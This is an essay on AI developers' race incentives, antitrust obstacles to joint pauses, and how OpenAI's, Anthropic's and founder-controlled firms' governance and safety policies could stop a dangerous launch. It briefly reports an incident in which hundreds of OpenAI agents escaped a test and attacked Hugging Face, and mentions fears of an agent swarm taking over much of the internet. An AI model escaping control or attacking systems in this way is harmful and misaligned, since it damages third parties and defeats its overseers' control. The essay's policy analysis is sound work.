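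Suppose that a company that releases alone makes only $9 billion, perhaps because customers are slow to switch. Waiting then pays if the company is more than 75% sure that its rival will wait too. If a company that waits alone makes $3 billion instead of $1 billion, that threshold falls to 50%. If, in addition, each company makes only $2 billion when both release, waiting pays whatever the rival does.

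Askell and her co-authors leave open how the problem depends on who develops AI, but ownership affects some of these numbers. Google's stake in Anthropic, for example, reduces what Google would lose by waiting alone. Limited liability makes cooperation harder, because owners who do not pay for harm to outsiders overvalue the outcome in which both developers release.

Safety research can also fail to help. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rival states that can use a technology before they know how to limit its dangers. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is intense and the lagging state is capable, it may go ahead while still behind. Making the technology safer may then lead a lagging state that was close to taking the risk to use it sooner. Suppose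 that state would gain 8 from using the technology and lose 100 in a disaster. It holds back when the chance of disaster is 10%. If researchers cut the chance to 6%, it goes ahead, and the actual risk rises from zero to 6%.

The figure of 100 is what the laggard itself would lose. This figure is smaller for a company whose shareholders can lose no more than their shares, so that company goes ahead sooner than one that counts everybody's losses. Publishing safety techniques is still usually a good idea, because it makes a rival that would have gone ahead anyway less dangerous.

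A leader can also persuade a rival to hold back by offering to share technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees to stay away from one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. No court has to enforce the deal, because each side loses by breaking it. But when the rewards of being first are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The paper is about governments, but a company could offer a competitor similar terms if its shareholders would accept giving away part of its lead.

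A more recent model, from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on AI risk, has two players who may each pause or race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes one of its four outcomes, "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The laggard stops racing if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips does not stop it. The players have no owners in this model either. But a laggard that counts only its investors' financial losses will put a lower figure on a catastrophe, so fear of one should be less likely to stop it racing.

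### Does the race remove cautious owners?

Competition is a stronger reason to doubt that ownership matters. A company that holds back loses customers, and later investors and researchers, until only companies that put growth first remain at the frontier. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, thinks this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer.

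AI developers lose sales as their models age. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some customers would have bought an older model if there had been no new one, so a six-month delay would reduce sales by less than 80%. But the same article cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that freely downloadable models are only about four months behind the leading ones. If the leading companies all released nothing better for four months, their customers could get something similar for much less.

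A large lead would give a company room to be careful, as the race model implies, but few companies have one. None of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has stayed on top of the market for long. Anthropic could be more cautious if its only competitors were the free models, but it has much less room for caution with OpenAI a few weeks behind or ahead.

Customers and staff who value safety are a more promising answer. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined the company because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an interest in this being true, and Mowshowitz (2026), who likes the idea, worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates praise whatever they think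 Anthropic wants to hear. One figure suggests that customers may value safety too. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, free models processed more than half of the text in August, yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers will pay extra for Claude, but they may be paying for better code.

One company's accident would hurt all of them, through new laws and frightened customers, so even profit-seeking owners should want the whole industry to be careful. But this shared damage does not stop a race. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every team loses everything in a disaster, and two teams still end up with a 50% chance of one. Shared damage gives owners a reason to support rules that bind everybody, but much less reason to hold back before their rivals do.

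### Staying at the frontier to influence it

Amodei instead concludes from the same pressure that a careful company should stay at the front, where it can invent safety methods, attract good people and press others to copy its practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes the industry is safer than it would have been without Anthropic. He concedes that although a leading company does more to raise the others' standards, it also speeds up the whole field.

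The race model gives a rough idea of how much influence such a company needs. With four teams, none of which knows any team's capabilities, and with enmity (e) and the importance of ability relative to corner-cutting (µ) both set to 1, the probability of disaster is 75%. A fifth team raises it to 80%. To bring it back to 75%, the newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all five teams to 0.8 or raise µ to 1.25. That is possible, but a company that joins the race and is only as careful as the others raises the risk. It is hard to say whether Anthropic has done enough to offset its own entry, because nobody can observe the industry without it.

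The argument for staying ahead also suits a company that wants to lead for ordinary reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for the race to slow down. Ten days later, it released what it called its most powerful model yet (The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?*). Neither fact shows bad faith, because an owner who sincerely believed in staying ahead would also have released the model. But this means the argument can justify almost any release that keeps the company in front. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he names no finding that would convince him.

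### Promises to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, for two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He said this had made progress drastically faster since the summer. The other was an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

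His plan has three steps:

- Companies admit independent evaluators with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with government support.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei thinks a slowdown of even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He writes that coordination would let companies do the work without sacrificing commercial advantage. According to Felstead, Anthropic had offered such conditional restraint in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but that stopping alone would only change who was in front.

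Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from misuse but do little about self-improvement, which happens inside the company. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was not among the early supporters, although his chief scientist had signed a related statement in July. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies used that statement to ask the American government to help build the tools for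 a slowdown in case it became necessary, according to Fortune (2026).

Neither Altman nor Musk offered to slow down alone, and apparently Anthropic did not either. In its prospectus, filed six weeks after the essay, Anthropic warned investors that less careful rivals might improve their models faster than it could, Yeni Şafak reports. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that accepting evaluators was the only step Anthropic would take alone.

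Anthropic soon went a little further. On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off its next big training run by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone, so the wait Anthropic accepted alone was about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment that might be lengthened. Häggström (2026), who wants development to stop altogether, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the offer is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless.

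Joint restraint is easier to reconcile with self-interest than restraint by one company. If every rival waits, few customers leave, so delay costs less and an owner who would not have waited alone may be willing to wait with the others. Owners could even profit from the delay, because companies that agreed to improve their models more slowly might also be able to stop cutting prices. The price of AI text processing fell by 97% from the end of 2024 to October 2026, according to figures from the research firm Morningstar that Yeni Şafak cites.

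That is why critics called the plan a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that strict rules would burden newcomers far more than Anthropic, which can afford to comply. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes more carefully between the plan's steps. Admitting evaluators costs Anthropic money and reduces its secrecy and freedom of action, so the offer is credible evidence of its intentions. The other two steps also bind its competitors. They may be good policy, but supporting them is weak evidence that an owner would give up profit, because a purely selfish owner might support them too.

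### Why a conditional promise needs inspectors

A promise to slow down if others do has little effect unless each company can see what the others are doing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and collected tens of thousands of signatures, but no lab paused. Felstead thinks none could be confident the others would follow.

Even imperfect inspection can deter cheating. In the earlier example, where both companies make $10 billion by waiting, one that cheats makes $12 billion if it isn't caught. If it is caught, the rival resumes work and both end up with $4 billion. Cheating stops paying once the chance of detection exceeds 25%. But if self-improving AI made undetected cheating worth $40 billion, inspectors would have to catch it more than 83% of the time. Inspection therefore has to be more reliable when the companies expect the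 next model to be more decisive.

Cheating may also be hard to detect. Amodei compares a limit on self-improvement with the SALT treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which capped missile numbers. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators based inside the company are meant to solve this problem, and Amodei points out that bank supervisors sometimes work this way.

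The arrangement has had early problems. Mowshowitz reports that the labs have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. METR, the nonprofit that inspects Anthropic, says it takes no money from AI companies, but one of its funders was co-founded by a man who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Accenture, another evaluator, receives $1 billion from Anthropic over five years. A rival deciding whether to hold back its own model would want inspectors who do not depend on the company they inspect.

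A pause agreement has to state what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Even honest inspectors need to know what to measure, and the companies have no accepted measure of how fast frontier AI is advancing. Limits on things inspectors can count, such as chips or the days between finishing a model and using it for research, are easier to enforce, but companies can get around them by making better use of whatever the agreement does not limit.

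### Competition law and joint slowdowns

American law makes such an agreement risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits for competition against the harm. A few kinds are illegal per se, which means courts accept no justification for them. Agreements to limit output are the classic case, and a joint pause might count as one because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing products.

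The legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, two AI governance researchers, proposed a scheme in which a developer pauses if its model fails a safety test, and the others then pause work on similar models. Felstead compares several versions. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can order pauses, the scheme is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still cuts another's output. A formal pact is the riskiest. The terms that would make it work, such as notification, inspection and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence that an illegal agreement exists.

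Developers that agree with each other to hold back their systems might break antitrust law even if their motive is good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. The association was a professional body, not a business run for shareholders, so a mission-controlled developer should not expect gentler treatment than an investor-controlled one. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and would owe three times the harm in damages if it lost.

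Existing antitrust exemptions, including one for joint research, offer only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In February 2026, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and they could issue guidance on when a safety pause would fall under the rule of reason. That would help with federal prosecutors, but state attorneys general and private claimants could still sue.

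A law that required companies to stop at a stated level of danger would remove most of the problem, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Unlike a voluntary pact, it would also bind companies that do not want to cooperate. Amodei's November proposals move in that direction by including a power for the authorities to block training or release when a model's safeguards do not match its abilities (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. President Trump had already rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

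## Legal documents: who has the power to say no

Without a pact or a law that binds the whole industry, restraint has to come from inside each company. Charters, share terms and agreements with regulators determine who may stop a launch, what they must consider, and who can take them to court. These documents don't show whether anyone would use these powers, and a cautious founder with no formal duty to the public may hold back more often than a committee that is reluctant to use its veto.

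A hypothetical case makes the documents easier to compare. A week before a launch, a developer's safety staff find that the new model can plan an attack on a power grid, and that its safeguards often fail to prevent this. The chief executive has heard the warning but still wants to launch.

### OpenAI's safety committee

At OpenAI, the staff could take their warning to a committee that has the power to halt the release. This power dates from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, each agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's list, and Delaware's is nearly the same.

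Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally weigh shareholders' returns against the public benefit. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits all of humanity. The memorandum expressly bars them from considering shareholders' financial interests. For example, a director who voted to launch a system because a delay would cost $5 billion would break this rule.

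But the rule does not always favour waiting. A director might believe that the model will speed up medical research, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead of less careful rivals to carry out its mission. Both are arguments about what benefits humanity, and both support the same vote as the profit motive. A court would find it very hard to tell which reason decided the director's vote.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so the staff in the imagined case would not have to show that anyone had broken a company rule. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every meeting of the for-profit's board and receives the same information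 as its directors.

The committee's power over training is less clear. The committee oversees development as well as release, but halting a release is the strongest measure on either state's list. A dangerous model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

Investors cannot remove the committee's members, but the nonprofit's board, which created the committee, presumably can. Apart from Kolter, all the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also sit on the board of the for-profit company. So if the committee stopped a launch, the people who could overrule it would mostly be directors of the company trying to launch.

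The nonprofit could also give its power away. It appoints the for-profit's directors as long as it holds a special class of stock, and its own board decides whether to keep that stock. It has to tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens its rights. The state can't veto these changes, but the notice gives it time to go to court.

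### The first year of the OpenAI agreements

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed whether OpenAI had kept these commitments. The group's lawyers had opposed the restructuring and still call it a major loss for the public, so they had reason to look for breaches. Of 20 commitments, they judged that OpenAI had kept five, presumed that it had kept another eight, and rated three as potentially broken. The other four were partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

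The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or its definition of "safety and security". One question raised in Not For Private Gain is whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The best evidence that the committee matters is Kolter's sworn testimony from May 2026. He said the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models he meant or how long they were delayed. But a committee that existed only for show would probably not have delayed any models.

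The Hugging Face attack is evidence on the other side. OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with a cybersecurity test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later, just before the attack. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain infers that the directors may have considered more than the mission. This is the weakest part of its review, because carelessness would have led to the same decisions, and those decisions may never have reached a director.

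The finding about staff is more convincing. The committee is made up of part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public sign that anyone works for it full-time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company "ensures safety". In the imagined case, the committee can act only if somebody tells it about the power grid within the week, and the people best placed to tell it work for the chief executive. Since January 2026, California law has protected safety staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, which should help.

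OpenAI also promised that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, would serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September it had not chosen one. It had added two directors to both boards, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

### Anthropic's trust, founders and staff

At Anthropic, directors who received the same warning would have a looser duty. The company's prospectus describes the usual balancing duty of a PBC, with no exception for safety. Its public purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When deciding whether to launch the model, a director could lawfully consider the cost of a delay, but he would have to show that he had weighed the danger too.

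The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to ensure that most of Anthropic's directors take the danger seriously. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, whose power over the board would grow as the company aged and raised money. In late 2023 the trust chose one of five directors, and now it chooses four of seven. Mowshowitz calls one of these four seats "trickier" than the others, and without it the trust would choose only three directors, less than a majority.

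The trust cannot stop a launch itself. It also cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It could replace its four directors with people who would vote to delay the model or dismiss Amodei, but that would be hard to do within a week. The staff would do better to go to the sitting directors. Two of them, Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell, form a safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

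The founders' single share has 50.1% of the votes, which elects the three directors the trust does not choose, but it does not decide launches either. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the share, because each has one vote on how to use it. The founders' day-to-day influence comes from their jobs. If several of them sided with the alarmed staff, the launch would probably stop without any vote.

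Employees other than the founders receive Class E stock, which carries no claim to profit and gives them a vote on only a few matters. According to Mowshowitz, the company allots it almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which could help or hurt restraint. They could do so if the trust appointed directors who cared mainly about growth, but also if it held back a model they wanted to launch.

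Overruling the trust may have been harder before the listing. *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the earlier charter, amending the trust's powers required approval from a set proportion of shareholders and at least 75% of the board. On a five-member board, that meant four directors, so once the trust had chosen three, at least two of them would have had to agree. According to the post, the separate trust agreement might offer a way round this protection. If the founders and staff can now overrule the trust without its directors, the trust has become weaker in this respect, even though it has gained seats.

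The founders' share and the employees' stock will both expire once enough of the founders have left. The board will then split into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, a traditional defence against hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company from then on, but he thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. He also doubts that the founders will have left before the most important decisions about AI are made.

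These terms do more to protect a chief executive who holds a model back than to restrain one who launches it recklessly. If Amodei decided to hold the model back, public shareholders could not remove him, because all the Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the votes and have no say over the trust's four seats. The company also warns them in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, so they could hardly claim that he had misled them. If he decided to launch, four directors would have to vote against him to stop it, relying on what his own employees told them.

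### Companies that a founder controls

At Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, the decision to hold back depends on one or two people. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes, according to its 2025 proxy statement (the document that companies send to shareholders before a vote). Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have roughly a quarter of Alphabet's votes, and together slightly more than half. If they disagreed, other shareholders could decide. The Straits Times notes that SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. He had about 79% of the votes before the listing, according to regulatory filings.

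None of these companies has a body like OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trust. In the imagined case, Meta's board could order Zuckerberg to delay the launch, but he could use his votes to replace the directors. If he chose to delay it himself, nobody could outvote him.

Company law gives such a founder more freedom to hold back than people often suppose, because it restricts the reasons a board can give for a delay much more than the delay itself. The strictest precedent is *eBay v. Newmark* (2010). The founders of Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, controlled the company and adopted a takeover defence to protect its public-service culture from eBay, a minority shareholder. A Delaware judge struck the defence down because directors of an ordinary company may not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for shareholders. But judges rarely question a business decision that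 directors make in good faith. If Meta's board said it was delaying a model because its use in an attack on a power grid would bring lawsuits and bans, the board would almost certainly win if shareholders sued.

Directors also have a duty to watch for danger. In 2015, contaminated Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. A shareholder sued the directors, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety. Directors of an AI developer could face a similar claim if they never heard about dangerous models. But directors who heard a warning and approved the launch in good faith would usually not be liable, so this duty gives boards more reason to ask about dangers than to hold a system back.

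SpaceX's AI business used to have a stronger duty. Musk founded xAI as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, but it gave up that status in 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. Musk controlled the company, so he could remove the duty when it no longer suited him. By contrast, OpenAI's for-profit company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission.

Meta's record on child safety shows how little other shareholders can do against a founder who holds a majority of the votes. Activists tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, according to The Straits Times, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, and its shareholders bear that cost.

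The table applies the imagined case to each structure. In every company, the chief executive can also stop the launch, and people the model harms can sue for damages afterwards.

| | Who can overrule the chief executive and stop the launch | Who can remove those people | Who can sue over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit's safety committee; the for-profit's board | The nonprofit's board | Two attorneys general; shareholders with 2% of the stock |
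| Anthropic | A majority of the board | The trust (four directors); shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes (three directors) | Shareholders with $2 million of stock |
| Meta | The board | Zuckerberg | Shareholders |
| Alphabet | The board | Page and Brin, if they agree | Shareholders |
| SpaceX | The board | Musk | Shareholders, possibly only large ones |
| Microsoft | The board | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Shareholders |

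### Going to court

A shareholder who thinks directors have failed in their duty usually has to sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Delaware lets a PBC's shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance profit and public benefit, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Anthropic is worth more than $1 trillion, so $2 million is a minute fraction of its stock and many investors qualify. OpenAI is unlisted and recently raised money at a value of $1.25 trillion, which makes 2% worth $25 billion. Few shareholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft are likely to own that much.

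These lawsuits are unlikely to stop a launch. Under the Delaware statute, directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgement would approve it. They owe no duty to members of the public who would benefit from the mission, so people who depend on the power grid cannot sue under the statute. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, where since 2025 a company may require shareholders to own as much as 3% of its stock before they can bring such a suit. Few investors are likely to own that much of a company as large as SpaceX.

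Unusually, the attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice describes its attorney general as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California can take disputes over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco. However, the memorandum provides for senior managers to meet California's officials quarterly, or more often if needed, and does not require OpenAI to report a safety warning as soon as it arises. The state might not learn about the power grid until after the launch. Its threat to sue matters more for slow changes, such as an attempt to weaken the nonprofit's control before OpenAI lists its shares.

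Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued OpenAI, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its founding mission. He also owns much of a competitor, which gave him another reason to sue. The case went to trial in 2026, and he lost in May because he had sued too late. Unless an appeal revives his claims, the case will not settle whether OpenAI's leaders broke any duty to the charity, or how far private people can enforce a charity's purpose. It was useful to outsiders mainly for the testimony, including Kolter's account of the two delays.

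### Staff and suppliers who want the launch

Takeovers can make a company that gives up profit for ethical reasons abandon its principles, which Hart and Zingales call "amoral drift." Suppose the company's shares trade at $100 but would be worth $120 without those principles, and a bidder offers $110. Each small shareholder knows that his own decision will not change the outcome, so he sells, even if they would all rather keep the company as it is. The special shares at OpenAI and Anthropic prevent this, because a bidder who bought every ordinary share still could not choose most of the directors.

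*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, describes pressure that such shares cannot block. Frontier developers depend on scarce researchers and on suppliers of computing capacity, many of whom are paid partly in future profits. They can influence a decision without votes by threatening to leave or to stop supplying the company.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. The directors had clear legal power to do so and owed investors no duty to make money. But OpenAI's staff owned equity in the company, which was then worth more than $80 billion, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him left the board, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

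The episode is strong evidence that legal control is not enough when employees can leave together, but weaker evidence about restraint. The directors said Altman had not been candid with them, not that they wanted to hold back a particular system. They also explained themselves so poorly that even staff who worried about safety had little reason to take their side.

Halting a release also threatens employees much less than dismissing a popular chief executive does. An employee with $5 million of shares would lose $100,000 on paper if a delay lowered the share price by 2%, but she could lose the full $5 million if a dismissal caused the company to fall apart. Few people would resign over the smaller loss. Kolter's testimony that nobody resisted his committee's requests fits this, although we can learn little from short delays about how staff would react to one that lasted a year.

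Suppliers may also have less reason to object to a delay than the Harvard note implies. Anthropic's draft prospectus listed $111 billion of cloud contracts with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, most of which it has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. A delayed launch would not reduce those payments. Google and Amazon would lose money mainly as shareholders, and their shares carry almost no votes. They would have more influence when Anthropic next needed chips.

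Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors in 2023 that what had happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. According to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, the company argued that the trust chose only some of the directors and could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. This was more reassuring when the trust chose one director of five. It now chooses a majority, and those directors can dismiss Amodei if they agree. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought that the structure would make the company more stable but that a similar crisis was still possible.

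Making it harder for the trust to act suddenly leaves investors better protected from a repeat of 2023, but gives the public less protection in the week before a dangerous launch. Anthropic's defenders can reply that directors who know the business and have the staff's confidence are more likely to win an argument about a launch than outsiders who appear only in a crisis. This seems right for ordinary disagreements, but it is less reassuring if the founders themselves have made the mistake.

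Giving employees votes according to what they have pledged to charity partly answers the Harvard note, because those who will keep the least profit get the most influence. But someone who has promised $10 million of stock to a malaria charity still wants that stock to keep its value. Although the pledge makes her motives less selfish, a delay that lowers the stock's value would still cost the charity money.

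### Ben & Jerry's and the definition of a mission

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's operated under a similar division of powers for much longer. Fried and Reiter (2026) named a risk after the company in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and chose the chief executive.

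The arrangement broke down when the two sides disagreed about what the mission covered. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Palestinian territories that Israel occupies. Unilever responded the next year by selling the Israeli business to a local company that would keep selling there. The independent board sued, a judge refused to block the sale while the case went on, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of silencing it over Gaza, and later said that Unilever had removed the chief executive because of the brand's activism. Unilever's ice-cream business became a separate company, Magnum, at the end of 2025. Magnum then set a nine-year limit on directors' terms, which made the board's chair ineligible to stay on.

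This history gives both an AI developer's investors and the public reason to worry. Guardians who have power over a company's mission but no stake in its profits may use that power for causes investors never expected to fund. If Anthropic's trustees blocked a product because of their views on foreign policy, shareholders would bear the cost and the world would be no safer from AI. Investors who foresee this may insist on weaker guardians from the start. The danger for the public is that an owner who controls the money and the management can wear the guardians down. A contract that gives guardians authority over "the mission" also leads to disputes about what the mission covers.

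The phrase "safety and security" creates the same difficulty for OpenAI's safety committee. It clearly covers a model that can help attack a power grid, but it may not cover a chatbot that makes lonely users dependent on it, or a decision to train a larger model next year. If management decides which questions fall under the phrase, the committee may never see the others.

OpenAI's nonprofit is in a stronger position than the ice-cream maker's board was, because it can appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. If managers hid a dangerous launch from the committee, the nonprofit could replace the directors who had let them. But nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be voting on whether to remove themselves.

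## Safety policies: what companies promised and what they kept

A chief executive cannot rewrite a charter or a share class alone, but a developer can change its own safety policy, so the policy gives outsiders less to rely on. Anthropic's board, for example, can amend its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no veto over the text. The promises are therefore weak evidence of restraint, and companies' actions once keeping them looked likely to hurt the business are better evidence.

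### Anthropic's original promise

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed its models of the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time at tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Each higher level required tighter security before training and stronger protection against misuse before release.

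Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards were not ready. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement supporting the British government's work on safety policies, describes this promise as perhaps the most notable part of the rules Anthropic was adopting unilaterally.

The policy also specified how a pause would start. Engineers would test a model whenever its effective computing power (the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. They aimed to set the tests so that a model would trigger them while it was still about a sixfold increase short of being dangerous. A model that just missed triggering one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. If a model triggered a test and the safeguards were missing, training would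 stop.

Anthropic also wrote that a rival's dangerous model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's own model to be dangerous. It expected to loosen its policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

Another clause committed Anthropic to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. The computing contracts it has signed since then make a long pause much harder to afford.

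### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic loosened several details before it changed the main promise. In October 2024 it stopped requiring the fixed tests and instead required staff to make a case that a model was far from the danger thresholds. It dropped the sixfold buffer and doubled the longest interval between full assessments to six months. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

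In May 2025, the month it first put level 3 safeguards into effect, Anthropic decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded one. That may be right, but relaxing a standard in the same month the company had to meet it invites suspicion.

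After these changes, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still contained the main promise, a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the unconditional promise. Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry. It writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

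Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI can automate the work of top research teams should be able to show that even attackers backed by powerful states could not cause a catastrophe by stealing it. Anthropic itself previously promised a security outcome, but it now promises only to complete ambitious research projects on security.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances, but those circumstances now depend on its competitors. The table summarizes the promises in version 3.4 of its safety policy, which took effect in July 2026.

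| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
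| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
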